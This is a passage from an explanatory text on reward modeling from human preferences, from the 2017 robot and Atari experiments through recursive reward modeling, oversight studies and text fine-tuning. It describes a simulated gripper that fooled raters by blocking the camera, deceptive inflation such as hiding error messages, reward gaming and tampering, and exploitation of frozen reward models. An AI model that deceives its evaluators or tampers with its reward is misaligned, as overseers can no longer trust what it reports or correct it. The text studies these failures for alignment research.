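With this allowance, the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, however large the gap in predicted reward between the two clips. A rater's mistake also adds less to the loss. If the predicted rewards differ by 10 and the rater picks the wrong clip, the plain formula adds about 10 to the loss, while the adjusted one adds about 3.

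Comparisons can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, which always passes the test in inverse reinforcement learning. Such a reward implies that raters will split evenly on every pair, so any steady preference contradicts it. How often raters prefer one clip to another also shows how far apart the two clips' total rewards are: 73 percent agreement corresponds to a gap of 1, and 88 percent to a gap of 2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier theorem about what comparisons can determine. If raters see everything and choose as the formula describes, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of every possible course of events up to an added constant, which is enough to determine the best policy.

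The theorem relies on people judging a clip by the sum of the rewards within it, and they may not. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, imagine two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum, because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When an action always has the same result, this shortfall, called regret, is

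$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big),$$

where $R$ is the sum of rewards in the clip and $V^*$ is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given state. The car heading for the wall ends in a state with a terrible $V^*$ and so has high regret. On preferences that Knox and colleagues gathered from people in a grid world, the regret formula predicted the choices better than the sum did, and the rewards they learned with it led to better policies. It has its own weak point, since it assumes that people can recognise good play when they see it.

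Contractors in the 2017 experiments were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation, which fits the simpler formula. A contractor who follows this instruction will prefer the car that hasn't yet crashed.

### Eight robots and seven games

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a written reward. The team hid this true reward from agents learning from comparisons and used it afterwards to measure the agents' performance. The team compared three sources of reward: human comparisons, comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and the true reward itself.

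The eight robotics tasks included one-legged, two-legged and four-legged walkers, a swimmer, an arm that reaches for a dot and two kinds of pendulum. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, agents did slightly better than those given the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a success. Christiano and colleagues add in the conference version of their paper that a change in the scale of the rewards might explain the result equally well.

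Atari games were harder, and the team collected 5,500 human comparisons on each of seven games. With artificial comparisons, the agents came close to ordinary training on *BeamRider* and *Pong*, learned more slowly on *Seaquest* and *Qbert*, and never matched it on *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*. Human comparisons usually worked about as well as the same number of artificial ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer artificial ones. Each human result comes from a single training run, and repeated runs can differ widely, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

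Agents trained on human feedback outperformed agents trained on the written reward on the four-legged robot, called Ant, and on the driving game *Enduro*. Contractors judging Ant had to check first whether the robot was standing upright. The written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but this simple bonus helped less. In *Enduro* an agent scores by overtaking other cars, which random driving rarely achieves. Raters preferred any progress towards overtaking, so the agent could learn before it first passed a car. It outperformed the standard algorithm that trained on the score, and Leike and colleagues describe the result as superhuman.

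The written reward wasn't wrong in either case, since the team used it to measure the agents. Human feedback did better by acting as a form of reward shaping. This is useful evidence about the speed of learning, but it doesn't test the boat-race problem, where the score rewarded the wrong behavior.

The clearest failure was *Qbert*, a game about hopping between blocks to change their colour. With human feedback the agent never got past the first level, although with artificial comparisons it eventually came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. Short clips of the game are confusing, and the raters may not have been able to tell which was better. Leike and colleagues say the method also "failed to work at all" on *Breakout*, but the 2017 paper reports substantial improvement there with artificial comparisons.

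The team gave the contractors a sentence or two of written guidance for each task, and Atari raters first had to play the game for five minutes. Some of the guidance was quite detailed. For the reaching arm, the team told raters that being near the dot for half the clip and far from it for the other half was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. Part of the specification was therefore still written down, but it was in English for readers who already knew what "upright" means, so nobody had to define the word in terms of joint angles.

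The standard robotics rewards encourage economical movement by subtracting a little for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A reward model trained on comparisons of videos can't learn to penalize something the videos don't show. Raters can't see torque in a video, so the team removed this penalty from the tasks.

The team also tested its design choices. Comparisons worked much better than numerical scores on the robot tasks, where the size of rewards varies widely. Neither was reliably better on Atari. People also gave comparisons more consistently than scores. The reward model got more information from a longer clip than from a single frame, but less per frame. People often found longer clips easier to compare on Atari because they gave more context.

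Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to compare a typical pair of clips, and the feedback for a whole task took between half an hour and five hours. For an Atari game, the team estimated about 25 dollars for computing and, at the US minimum wage, about 36 dollars for labour. They concluded that there was little point in reducing the number of comparisons much further, since the computing and labour costs were already comparable.

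*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes Matthew Rahtz's attempt to reproduce the method. He expected it to take three months, but it took eight, and he spent about $850 on computing. Even on a toy task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had worked once succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. For a couple of months, his agents failed to learn because of an error in how he rescaled rewards and images. His reward model predicted the comparisons well throughout that time, so checking its accuracy, the obvious test, did not show whether an agent could learn from it.

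### A backflip and the formula for one

The experiments most relevant to specification had no written reward, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves. They used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the *Enduro* agent to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent kept level much of the time, although changes of scenery disrupted this behavior.

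The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a flat simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot, joined by three hinges. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, Hopper could flip backwards, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time.

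The researchers also tried to write a reward function for the same trick, which took them two hours. They arrived at

$$\text{reward} = b \times (1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,k).$$

The published code refers to the robot's measurements by number. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, which documents a later version of the simulator, explains what they stand for:

| Term | Name in the code | What it measures |
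|---|---|---|
| $b$ | backroll | how fast the torso rotates backwards |
| $h$ | height | height of the torso |
| $p$ | vel_act | torque at each hinge times the speed at which the hinge turns, added over the three hinges |
| $k$ | backslide | how fast the torso travels backwards |

The formula multiplies the other terms by the speed of backward rotation, so a robot that jumps high without turning gets no reward, and one that rolls forwards usually gets a negative reward. If the torso is turning backwards at 5 radians per second, with no push from the joints and no backward travel, the reward is $5 \times 1.375$, or about 6.9, at the robot's starting height of 1.25 metres. At 2 metres it rises to 8, so the formula favours turning while high in the air. The third term is mechanical power, which is large when the joints push hard in the direction they are already moving, as in a vigorous jump.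 The last term adds a little for moving backwards.

The formula has no term for landing. The robot presumably has to land somehow to keep rotating, but the formula doesn't reward it for finishing upright or looking like a gymnast. The robot did learn to flip, though OpenAI considered the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons. A person watching a clip takes the landing into account without having to think of it beforehand.

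The comparison is informal, because the same team wrote the formula, gave the feedback and judged the elegance. Still, writing the formula required knowing which measurements the simulator provided and how to combine them, while comparing clips only required recognising a backflip. Amodei told The Register that the results were so far limited to very simple environments, but he named writing and technical support among the tasks where the method might eventually be useful.

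### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested whether feedback had to continue during training. They gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, trained the reward model on them, and then trained the agent without collecting any more. The agent performed poorly. In *Pong*, a simple version of table tennis, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in rallies that could go on indefinitely.

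The program that read the true score answered every comparison in this test correctly, so human error can't explain the rallies. They happened because the clips came from a poor player. A beginner at *Pong* misses most balls, so early clips presumably show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model can learn from them that missing is bad but learn little about winning. Once the agent stops missing, it spends its time in situations that none of the comparisons covered.

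Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model then has to extrapolate and can overestimate the reward. Training steers the agent towards whatever the model overrates. The 2016 agenda had described this danger for learned rewards, and the behaviour resembles the boat's circling in the lagoon. But the boat was exploiting points that a game designer had deliberately awarded, while the *Pong* agent was exploiting a gap in the data, where nobody had expressed a preference.

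Online feedback corrects such gaps in the learned reward as they appear. If people keep judging the agent's current behaviour, they see clips of the rallies. A rater who compares a rally with a clip of the agent winning a point will choose the point, and the reward model lowers its estimate for rallying. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback needs to be "intertwined" with the training of the agent. The *Pong* result shows what can go wrong when a learned reward is frozen, which was one of the 2016 agenda's tentative defences. Later experiments with frozen reward models, on games and on language models, showed the same problem on a larger scale.

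Online feedback also requires people to be available while the agent trains. The 2017 contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and worked at uneven rates, which may have concentrated their judgements on a few kinds of situation. If the agent keeps training after they stop, it relies on a reward model that no one is correcting, as the *Pong* agent did. The more serious weakness is that raters can correct only the faults they notice.

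### The gripper and the camera

OpenAI's announcement describes a case in which human feedback made things worse. A simulated robot had to grasp an object while people judged it from video. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI shows this in a short animation but doesn't say how often it happened or how many comparisons it took. A flat image from one camera doesn't show depth well, so a gripper in front of an object looks much like a gripper around it, and it is easier to achieve. At some point the robot must have done this by chance. The raters preferred those clips, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the policy did it more often. More comparisons from the same people would have reinforced the behavior.

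The gripper exploited much the same weakness as the cleaning robot that closes its eyes, except that it blocked the raters' view instead of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. Raters could then see that the gripper was well in front of the object, so the trick no longer earned a reward.

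Lang and colleagues, who mention this case as an early example, have worked out the general problem. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ what the rater saw of it, and $G(s)$ its true total reward. The rater has to guess what happened from what was visible, and $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability that he or she gives to each possibility $s'$. If the raters choose according to these guesses, the reward model learns

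$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid o(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

which is how good the behaviour looks. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and a rater who sees the gripper over the object thinks it 80 percent likely that the robot is holding it. The fake grasp then has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0.8. An honest near miss, with the gripper plainly to one side, gets 0 on both. Unless the robot can manage real grasps often enough to earn more, training will favour the fake.

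Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always produce the same view, a policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but isn't truly the best must differ from the best policy in at least one of two ways. It may lead raters to overestimate it more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real reward so that raters underestimate it less, which they call overjustification, like an employee who spends the afternoon documenting the morning's work. The gripper is a case of inflation, as is their example of a software assistant that hides error messages from its user.

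In this formula, the white lines changed $o(s)$. They gave the raters the one fact they lacked, so a fake grasp no longer looked like a real one. They don't show how firmly the robot holds the object, whether it has damaged it, or what is happening outside the frame. In another task, raters will be unable to see something else, and another robot may find a different angle that misleads them. Someone also had to notice the trick before anyone could add the lines, and the raters judging the grasps had been approving it. The repair therefore resembles a patch to a written reward function, such as subtracting points for the broken vase, because it blocks only the exploit that someone has discovered.

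Lang and colleagues considered two more general remedies. The first, which they regard as unrealistic, is for raters to know exactly which policy they are watching and reason perfectly about it. Raters would then allow for any misleading behavior, and the gap between $G_{\text{obs}}$ and $G$ would disappear on average. The second is for designers to model what raters can't see and correct for it when they train the reward model. This sometimes recovers the true reward completely. In other realistic cases, even unlimited feedback leaves several rewards that fit equally well, and choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

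## Reward modeling as a research programme, 2018

Reward modeling had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it had also taught another to only appear to grasp an object. In November 2018, a DeepMind team proposed extending the method from games and simulated robots to tasks such as writing software or running a business. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research direction for creating agents that behave as their users intend.

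Reward modeling, as the team called the method, separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The user judges outcomes, and the reinforcement learning algorithm works out which earlier actions led to them. In other methods, people reward each action as it happens. They must already know which actions lead to success, which limits how far the agent can surpass them. The separation also helps to locate faults. When the agent behaves badly, the objective is wrong if the reward model scores that behaviour highly, and the learning has gone wrong if the model scores it correctly. Researchers can also switch to a more capable agent as algorithms improve, although it will be better at finding the reward model's mistakes.

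Leike and colleagues hoped to remove all design specification problems at once. Their list includes side effects, resisting or seeking shutdown, cheating when no supervisor is watching, breaking out of containment, and building other agents to help with a task. Other researchers, some of them at DeepMind, were designing a penalty for side effects alone. Leike and colleagues reasoned that people know intuitively what they would not want an agent to do in each of these cases, so a reward model with the right data could learn to penalise all of them. They called this a "one-stop solution", but warned that success was not guaranteed and that the paper was not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

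### Two assumptions and an existence proof

The programme assumes that a model can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy. Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn what others want, and that neural networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled examples. This avoids the difficulty that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, because nobody has to write the concept down. But a cat classifier usually labels ordinary photographs, while a reward model scores a policy that training pushes towards whatever the reward model overrates. The accuracy it needs therefore depends on how hard the policy optimises, and the assumption doesn't specify a level.

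Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, as with the backflip. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, since judging whether "yes" is correct takes as much knowledge as answering. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than producing one.

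To justify their ambition, they give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. A history is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Let $H$ be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids every problem on the list. As long as some such history is achievable, we can define

$$r(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \in H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

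and pay this reward every few steps. An agent that maximises it will always behave well.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only the objection that no suitable reward function exists. It defines the reward by referring to the set of good histories, and describing that set was the original problem. The same argument would show that a perfect handwritten reward function exists, which nobody had denied. Amodei and colleagues had made a similar point in 2016 about the cleaning robot that sees only part of the office. Leike and colleagues call their example trivial and note that it leaves open whether the reward model has enough capacity to represent $r$, whether it can learn $r$ from a practical amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent's behaviour will end up close enough to $H$.

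### Agents that help to judge other agents

People can't evaluate some outcomes even when they can see them. Few people can read machine code, and nobody can tell at a glance what a new gene will do to an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. The user first trains an agent $A_1$ on a task simple enough to judge unaided. At each later step $k$, $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate the work of a more capable agent $A_k$.

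The main example in "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Giving it feedback is slow, because a rater has to read a whole novel to judge it. Other agents could assist the rater by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so raters can train the assistants with ordinary reward modeling. The rater then uses the assistants' reports to judge the novel.

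The user has to divide the evaluation so that nothing important is missing. If no assistant checks whether the plot copies an existing book, for example, the writing agent may not be penalized for copying one. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might push a neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. The vase example has the same problem, but there the omission is from the reward rather than from the list of things to check. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose this list and another could look for omissions.

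They support the recursion with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In ordinary reward modeling the agent proposes a behaviour $x$ and the user checks it, which resembles solving

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x),$$

or "there is an $x$ that passes the check". Finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once may take exponential time with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, which Leike and colleagues take as support for their assumption about evaluation. With one assistant the problem becomes

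$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y),$$

or "there is an $x$ that passes whatever $y$ the assistant brings up". For the novel, $x$ is the book and $y$ might be any criticism of it. Each further level of recursion adds another quantifier, and a finite number of alternating quantifiers is enough to write down almost every formal statement that interests mathematicians. They conclude that the method may cover a very general space of tasks.

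The analogy depends on two idealised assumptions. The user must evaluate $\varphi$ correctly at the lowest level, and "for every $y$" requires an assistant that never misses a decisive criticism, although a trained assistant will miss some.

Leike and colleagues therefore leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. They compare the result they hope for to proof by induction: if $A_1$ is aligned, and an aligned assistant always leads to an aligned successor, then every agent in the chain is aligned. This argument requires every step to preserve alignment, and small losses add up. If each level independently lost 5 percent of what the user cares about, roughly 77 percent would remain after five levels. They hope to make the process self-correcting, for instance by using several agents at once or training agents to look for mistakes.

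### Five obstacles

The agenda names five challenges, any of which could stop the method from scaling up.

Training an accurate reward model may require more feedback than developers can afford. With unlimited data from the right situations, a lookup table could serve as the reward model. In practice, success depends on how well a model generalises from the judgements that people can supply. Existing material, such as films, may help. Leike and colleagues estimate that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million.

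Feedback may also come from the wrong distribution of situations. The reward model has to be accurate about states the agent has never visited, so that it can steer the agent towards good ones and away from bad ones. Common neural networks extrapolate linearly, so their reward estimates can approach plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. This is one way a learned reward could acquire the "pathologically high values" that the 2016 agenda warned about.

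Reward hacking, the third challenge, takes two forms. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a reward function or reward model that scores the wrong behaviour highly, as the CoastRunners boat did. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It could corrupt the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model receives, the program that runs the model, or the memory that stores the result. A more accurate reward model would reduce gaming, but preventing tampering requires secure software, secure hardware and protected feedback.

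Leike and colleagues were unsure whether better reward models could overcome gaming in practice, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They already had an Atari example of an agent exploiting a frozen reward model. They described a more principled defence against tampering, in which an agent that plans ahead could score each imagined future with its current reward model. The current model would give no extra reward to a future in which the agent had rewritten the reward model to give a million points, so the agent would have no incentive to rewrite it.

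The distinction between gaming and tampering is less clear when people give the feedback. The gripper that moved in front of the camera corrupted the raters' judgements without touching any software. This counts as gaming if the raters' mistaken approval is treated as an error in the reward, and as tampering if the raters are treated as part of the process that produces the reward. Either way, a reward model that fitted their answers more closely would not have prevented it.

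Some outcomes are unacceptable even once, because outside a simulation the agent can't restart after a disaster. A personal assistant can't take back an email, for example. Ordinary online feedback arrives only after the agent has acted, so users could comment on hypothetical cases in advance. They might do this in words, since generated videos of unfamiliar situations might be incomprehensible. A learned constraint could also block an action outright, which may work better than a large penalty because later rewards can outweigh the penalty.

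Finally, an agent may fail to pursue a correct reward. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap and define it as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's behaviour. Sparse rewards, too little exploration and unfamiliar conditions can cause it. The gap overlaps with the inner alignment problem, and learning the reward from people does not close it.

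The agenda explicitly leaves out the "preference payload", which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users against each other, and when the agent should disobey. It considers a single agent with a single user and is presented as neutral between ethical views as long as someone can supply enough feedback. But in practice, a laboratory trains one reward model on conflicting judgements from many raters.

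### Summarising books from summaries

In the first large test of the recursive idea, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). The team included Leike and Christiano. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens, or word pieces, at a time, while the books used for training averaged more than 100,000 words, so a fixed procedure cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. At each level, raters compared summaries with the text the model had just been given. Judging whole-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement, because raters would have had to read the books.

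Wu and colleagues found some support for the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Raters compared two summaries of a short passage about three times as fast as they wrote one. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons did significantly better on this summarization task than one trained on 20,000 written summaries.

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 percent scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but human summaries were significantly better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

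The errors did accumulate. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single level. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model, which could not see the context, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A rater at the next level up sees only the summaries, so such a mistake looks like part of the story. Feedback from the upper levels didn't fix this. Models trained only on the first group of chunks and its combined summary did about as well as models trained at every level. The last large model trained at every level was noticeably worse than the one before it.

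Wu and colleagues describe their procedure as a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower summaries are meant to help people judge the higher ones. However, it divided the task in a fixed way, which suits summarization better than many other tasks. They note that a slow build-up of resentment may be a main theme of a novel even though each sign of it is too minor to include in any chapter summary.

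A later experiment found the same weakness in a different kind of task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini break questions into parts and answer the parts it was confident about, while people answered the rest. On the questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points for factual questions that need a web search, 18 for expert-level exam questions and 25 for reading long passages. Each group had at most a few dozen questions. There was no gain on three tests that required spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model split up the content of a conversation, so that none of the parts dealt with whether the speaker was being deceptive.

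*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points to a further difficulty with dividing up research. It argues that current schemes assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. But one part of assessing whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers might be deciding how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Such schemes are still useful if the parts are at least easier to judge than the whole, though how often that holds for alignment research is an open question.

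### Critics and critics of critics

An assistant can also help by pointing out flaws. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI language models to criticise summaries that answered a question about a passage. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. The team asked raters to list every flaw they could find, unaided or with eight critiques from the model.

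Raters with critiques found about 50 percent more flaws, and they lowered their average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Because these raters might have been accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues also asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Unassisted raters found the hidden flaw 27 percent of the time, and assisted raters found it 45 percent of the time. The people who wrote these summaries considered 71 percent of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted raters' criticisms. The extra criticisms were therefore mostly genuine, but assisted raters still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

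Larger models wrote more convincing summaries but were also better at criticising their own work, and the second effect was stronger. This is encouraging for recursion because evaluation has to keep up with ability. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. They found evidence that models fail to state some of the problems they can detect, and no clear sign that this gap shrinks in larger models. A rater can't check a flaw that the assistant doesn't describe. The study measured how many flaws people found but did not train a reward model on the assisted judgements.

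In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested the recursion more directly. They recruited 32 graduates in China to answer multiple-choice questions. Other participants then read two answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict, and others read two critiques and did the same. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent for the original answers to 83 percent for critiques and 91 percent for critiques of critiques. A third round reached 94 percent. Asking more people would also have helped, so they compared the third round with a vote among seven independent answers, which takes about the same effort and reached 86 percent.

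The results were less regular when a language model wrote the answers and critiques and a person made only the final judgement. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts with Qwen2.5-72B, on questions that the model answered correctly some of the time.

| Who gives the verdict | Mathematics | English reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person answering alone | 43.8 | 34.4 |
| The model answering alone | 63.3 | 65.6 |
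| A person judging the model's answers | 68.8 | 67.2 |
| A person judging the model's critiques | 70.3 | 64.1 |
| A person judging its critiques of critiques | 65.6 | 71.9 |

People who could not match the model on their own did slightly better than it when they judged its answers, as reward modeling requires. Further levels sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, but the tests were so small that a difference of a few points is only a handful of questions.

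With no person involved, the models' critiques mostly failed to improve on the models' first answers. A smaller Qwen model gave the right verdict 98 percent of the time when both answers it read were right, and about 1 percent of the time when both were wrong. A chain of such critics would pass almost all of these errors upwards.

### When the assistant is wrong

Recursive reward modeling gives the user more and more help, so it depends on the user noticing when the help is bad. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by fact-checking 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, with a confidence level based on how often 50 runs agreed. It was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of human raters.

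On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were 71.3 percent accurate and the AI 60.5 percent. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of showing raters the AI's work. Seeing its verdict with its reasoning or confidence made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no significant gain on average. Seeing an argument for each verdict neither helped nor harmed. Only search results and quoted evidence, shown without a verdict or reasoning, helped raters when the AI was right without harming their accuracy when it was wrong. With this assistance, combined accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

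After more practice, individual raters' unassisted accuracy over the whole set rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence then no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate.

Xu and colleagues looked for the same gain on a wider range of tasks. More than 420 people answered their 1,886 questions, which came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. After the team excluded one source that was too easy for the AI, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for a majority vote of people. Combining the two by confidence gave 69.3 percent, 0.4 points more than GPT-5-mini alone.

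People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. The AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions, because it was about as confident when wrong as when right. The team also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people's improvement was not statistically significant.

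The participants were ordinary people recruited online, so specialists might catch more of the AI's mistakes. But the recursive scheme is meant for tasks where the user knows less than the system, and there a user who mostly copies the assistant adds little to its judgement.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using these scalable oversight protocols in production, although laboratories don't publish everything they do. Some newer reward models have taken over part of the assistant's role by writing a critique before they give a score or a preference. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent findings that such a model can predict the right preference and still give unreliable reasons for it. A person who reads the critique to check the verdict may therefore find a faulty argument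 for a correct choice.

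## Moving the method to text: continuation and summarisation, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI moved reward modelling from robots and games to written English. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, focused on summaries, used larger models and supervised the raters much more closely. Summarisation suited a learned reward because nobody has a formula for a good summary and researchers already distrusted the automatic scores then in use.

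### A fluent starting point and a penalty for leaving it

The 2017 agents began by moving at random, whereas a pretrained language model can already write fluent English. It writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token, so it is already a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward model also starts as a copy of a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

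In 2017 the reward model gave a reward at every step of a clip. For text, it reads the prompt $x$ and the complete response $y$ and gives one score, $r(x,y)$. The learning algorithm has to work out which tokens earned it. The formula that links scores to choices is otherwise the same as before. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four responses, because reading the prompt takes most of the effort, and they extended the formula to four options:

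$$P(\text{rater picks } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

A policy that maximises $r$ alone soon stops writing English. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which scored how positive a text was. The policy continued every story with nearly the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", and its output averaged a score equivalent to 99.97 percent positive. They therefore trained on a modified reward, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others:

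$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the policy gives to the response, $\rho(y|x)$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a response is 20 times more likely under the policy than under the starting model, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence the name KL penalty.

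The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more likely to be reliable. It also discourages the policy from giving the same answer to every prompt. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The starting model thus supplied part of the specification without anyone having to write it down, much as a default state of the world did in the side-effect penalties of the same period.

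The protection has limits, which follow from the best possible policy under the penalty:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is a million times less likely to write one response than another, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the two become equally likely once the first response's reward is 1.4 points higher. That gap is not large, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 across the starting model's outputs. The penalty discourages strange text without ruling it out. It also does little against bad text that the starting model already writes fairly often.

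*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) later used the same relationship to drop the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $r$ gives the reward in terms of $\pi$ and $\rho$, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels when two responses are compared. Comparisons can then train the policy directly, without reinforcement learning, and the summaries in its tests matched or beat those from the older method. The objective still comes from the comparisons, so it includes any mistakes in them.

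### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

In the style tasks, the policy read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. After training with 5,000 human judgements, raters preferred the policy's continuations to those of the starting model 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for vivid description. They also preferred the cheerful policy to one trained on the Amazon classifier 77 percent of the time, so a few thousand direct judgements worked better than a ready-made proxy for cheerfulness. Using four times as many judgements did not clearly improve the results, and neither did collecting them while the policy trained.

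Summarisation took 60,000 human judgements, on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Here feedback during training did help, and raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained without it about two thirds of the time. Raters also preferred them to the human-written reference summaries, by 96 percent to 4 on Reddit and 84 to 16 on news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying because the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent on news, although it had learned to skip greetings and other preamble. Raters slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the source's first three sentences to the policy's own.

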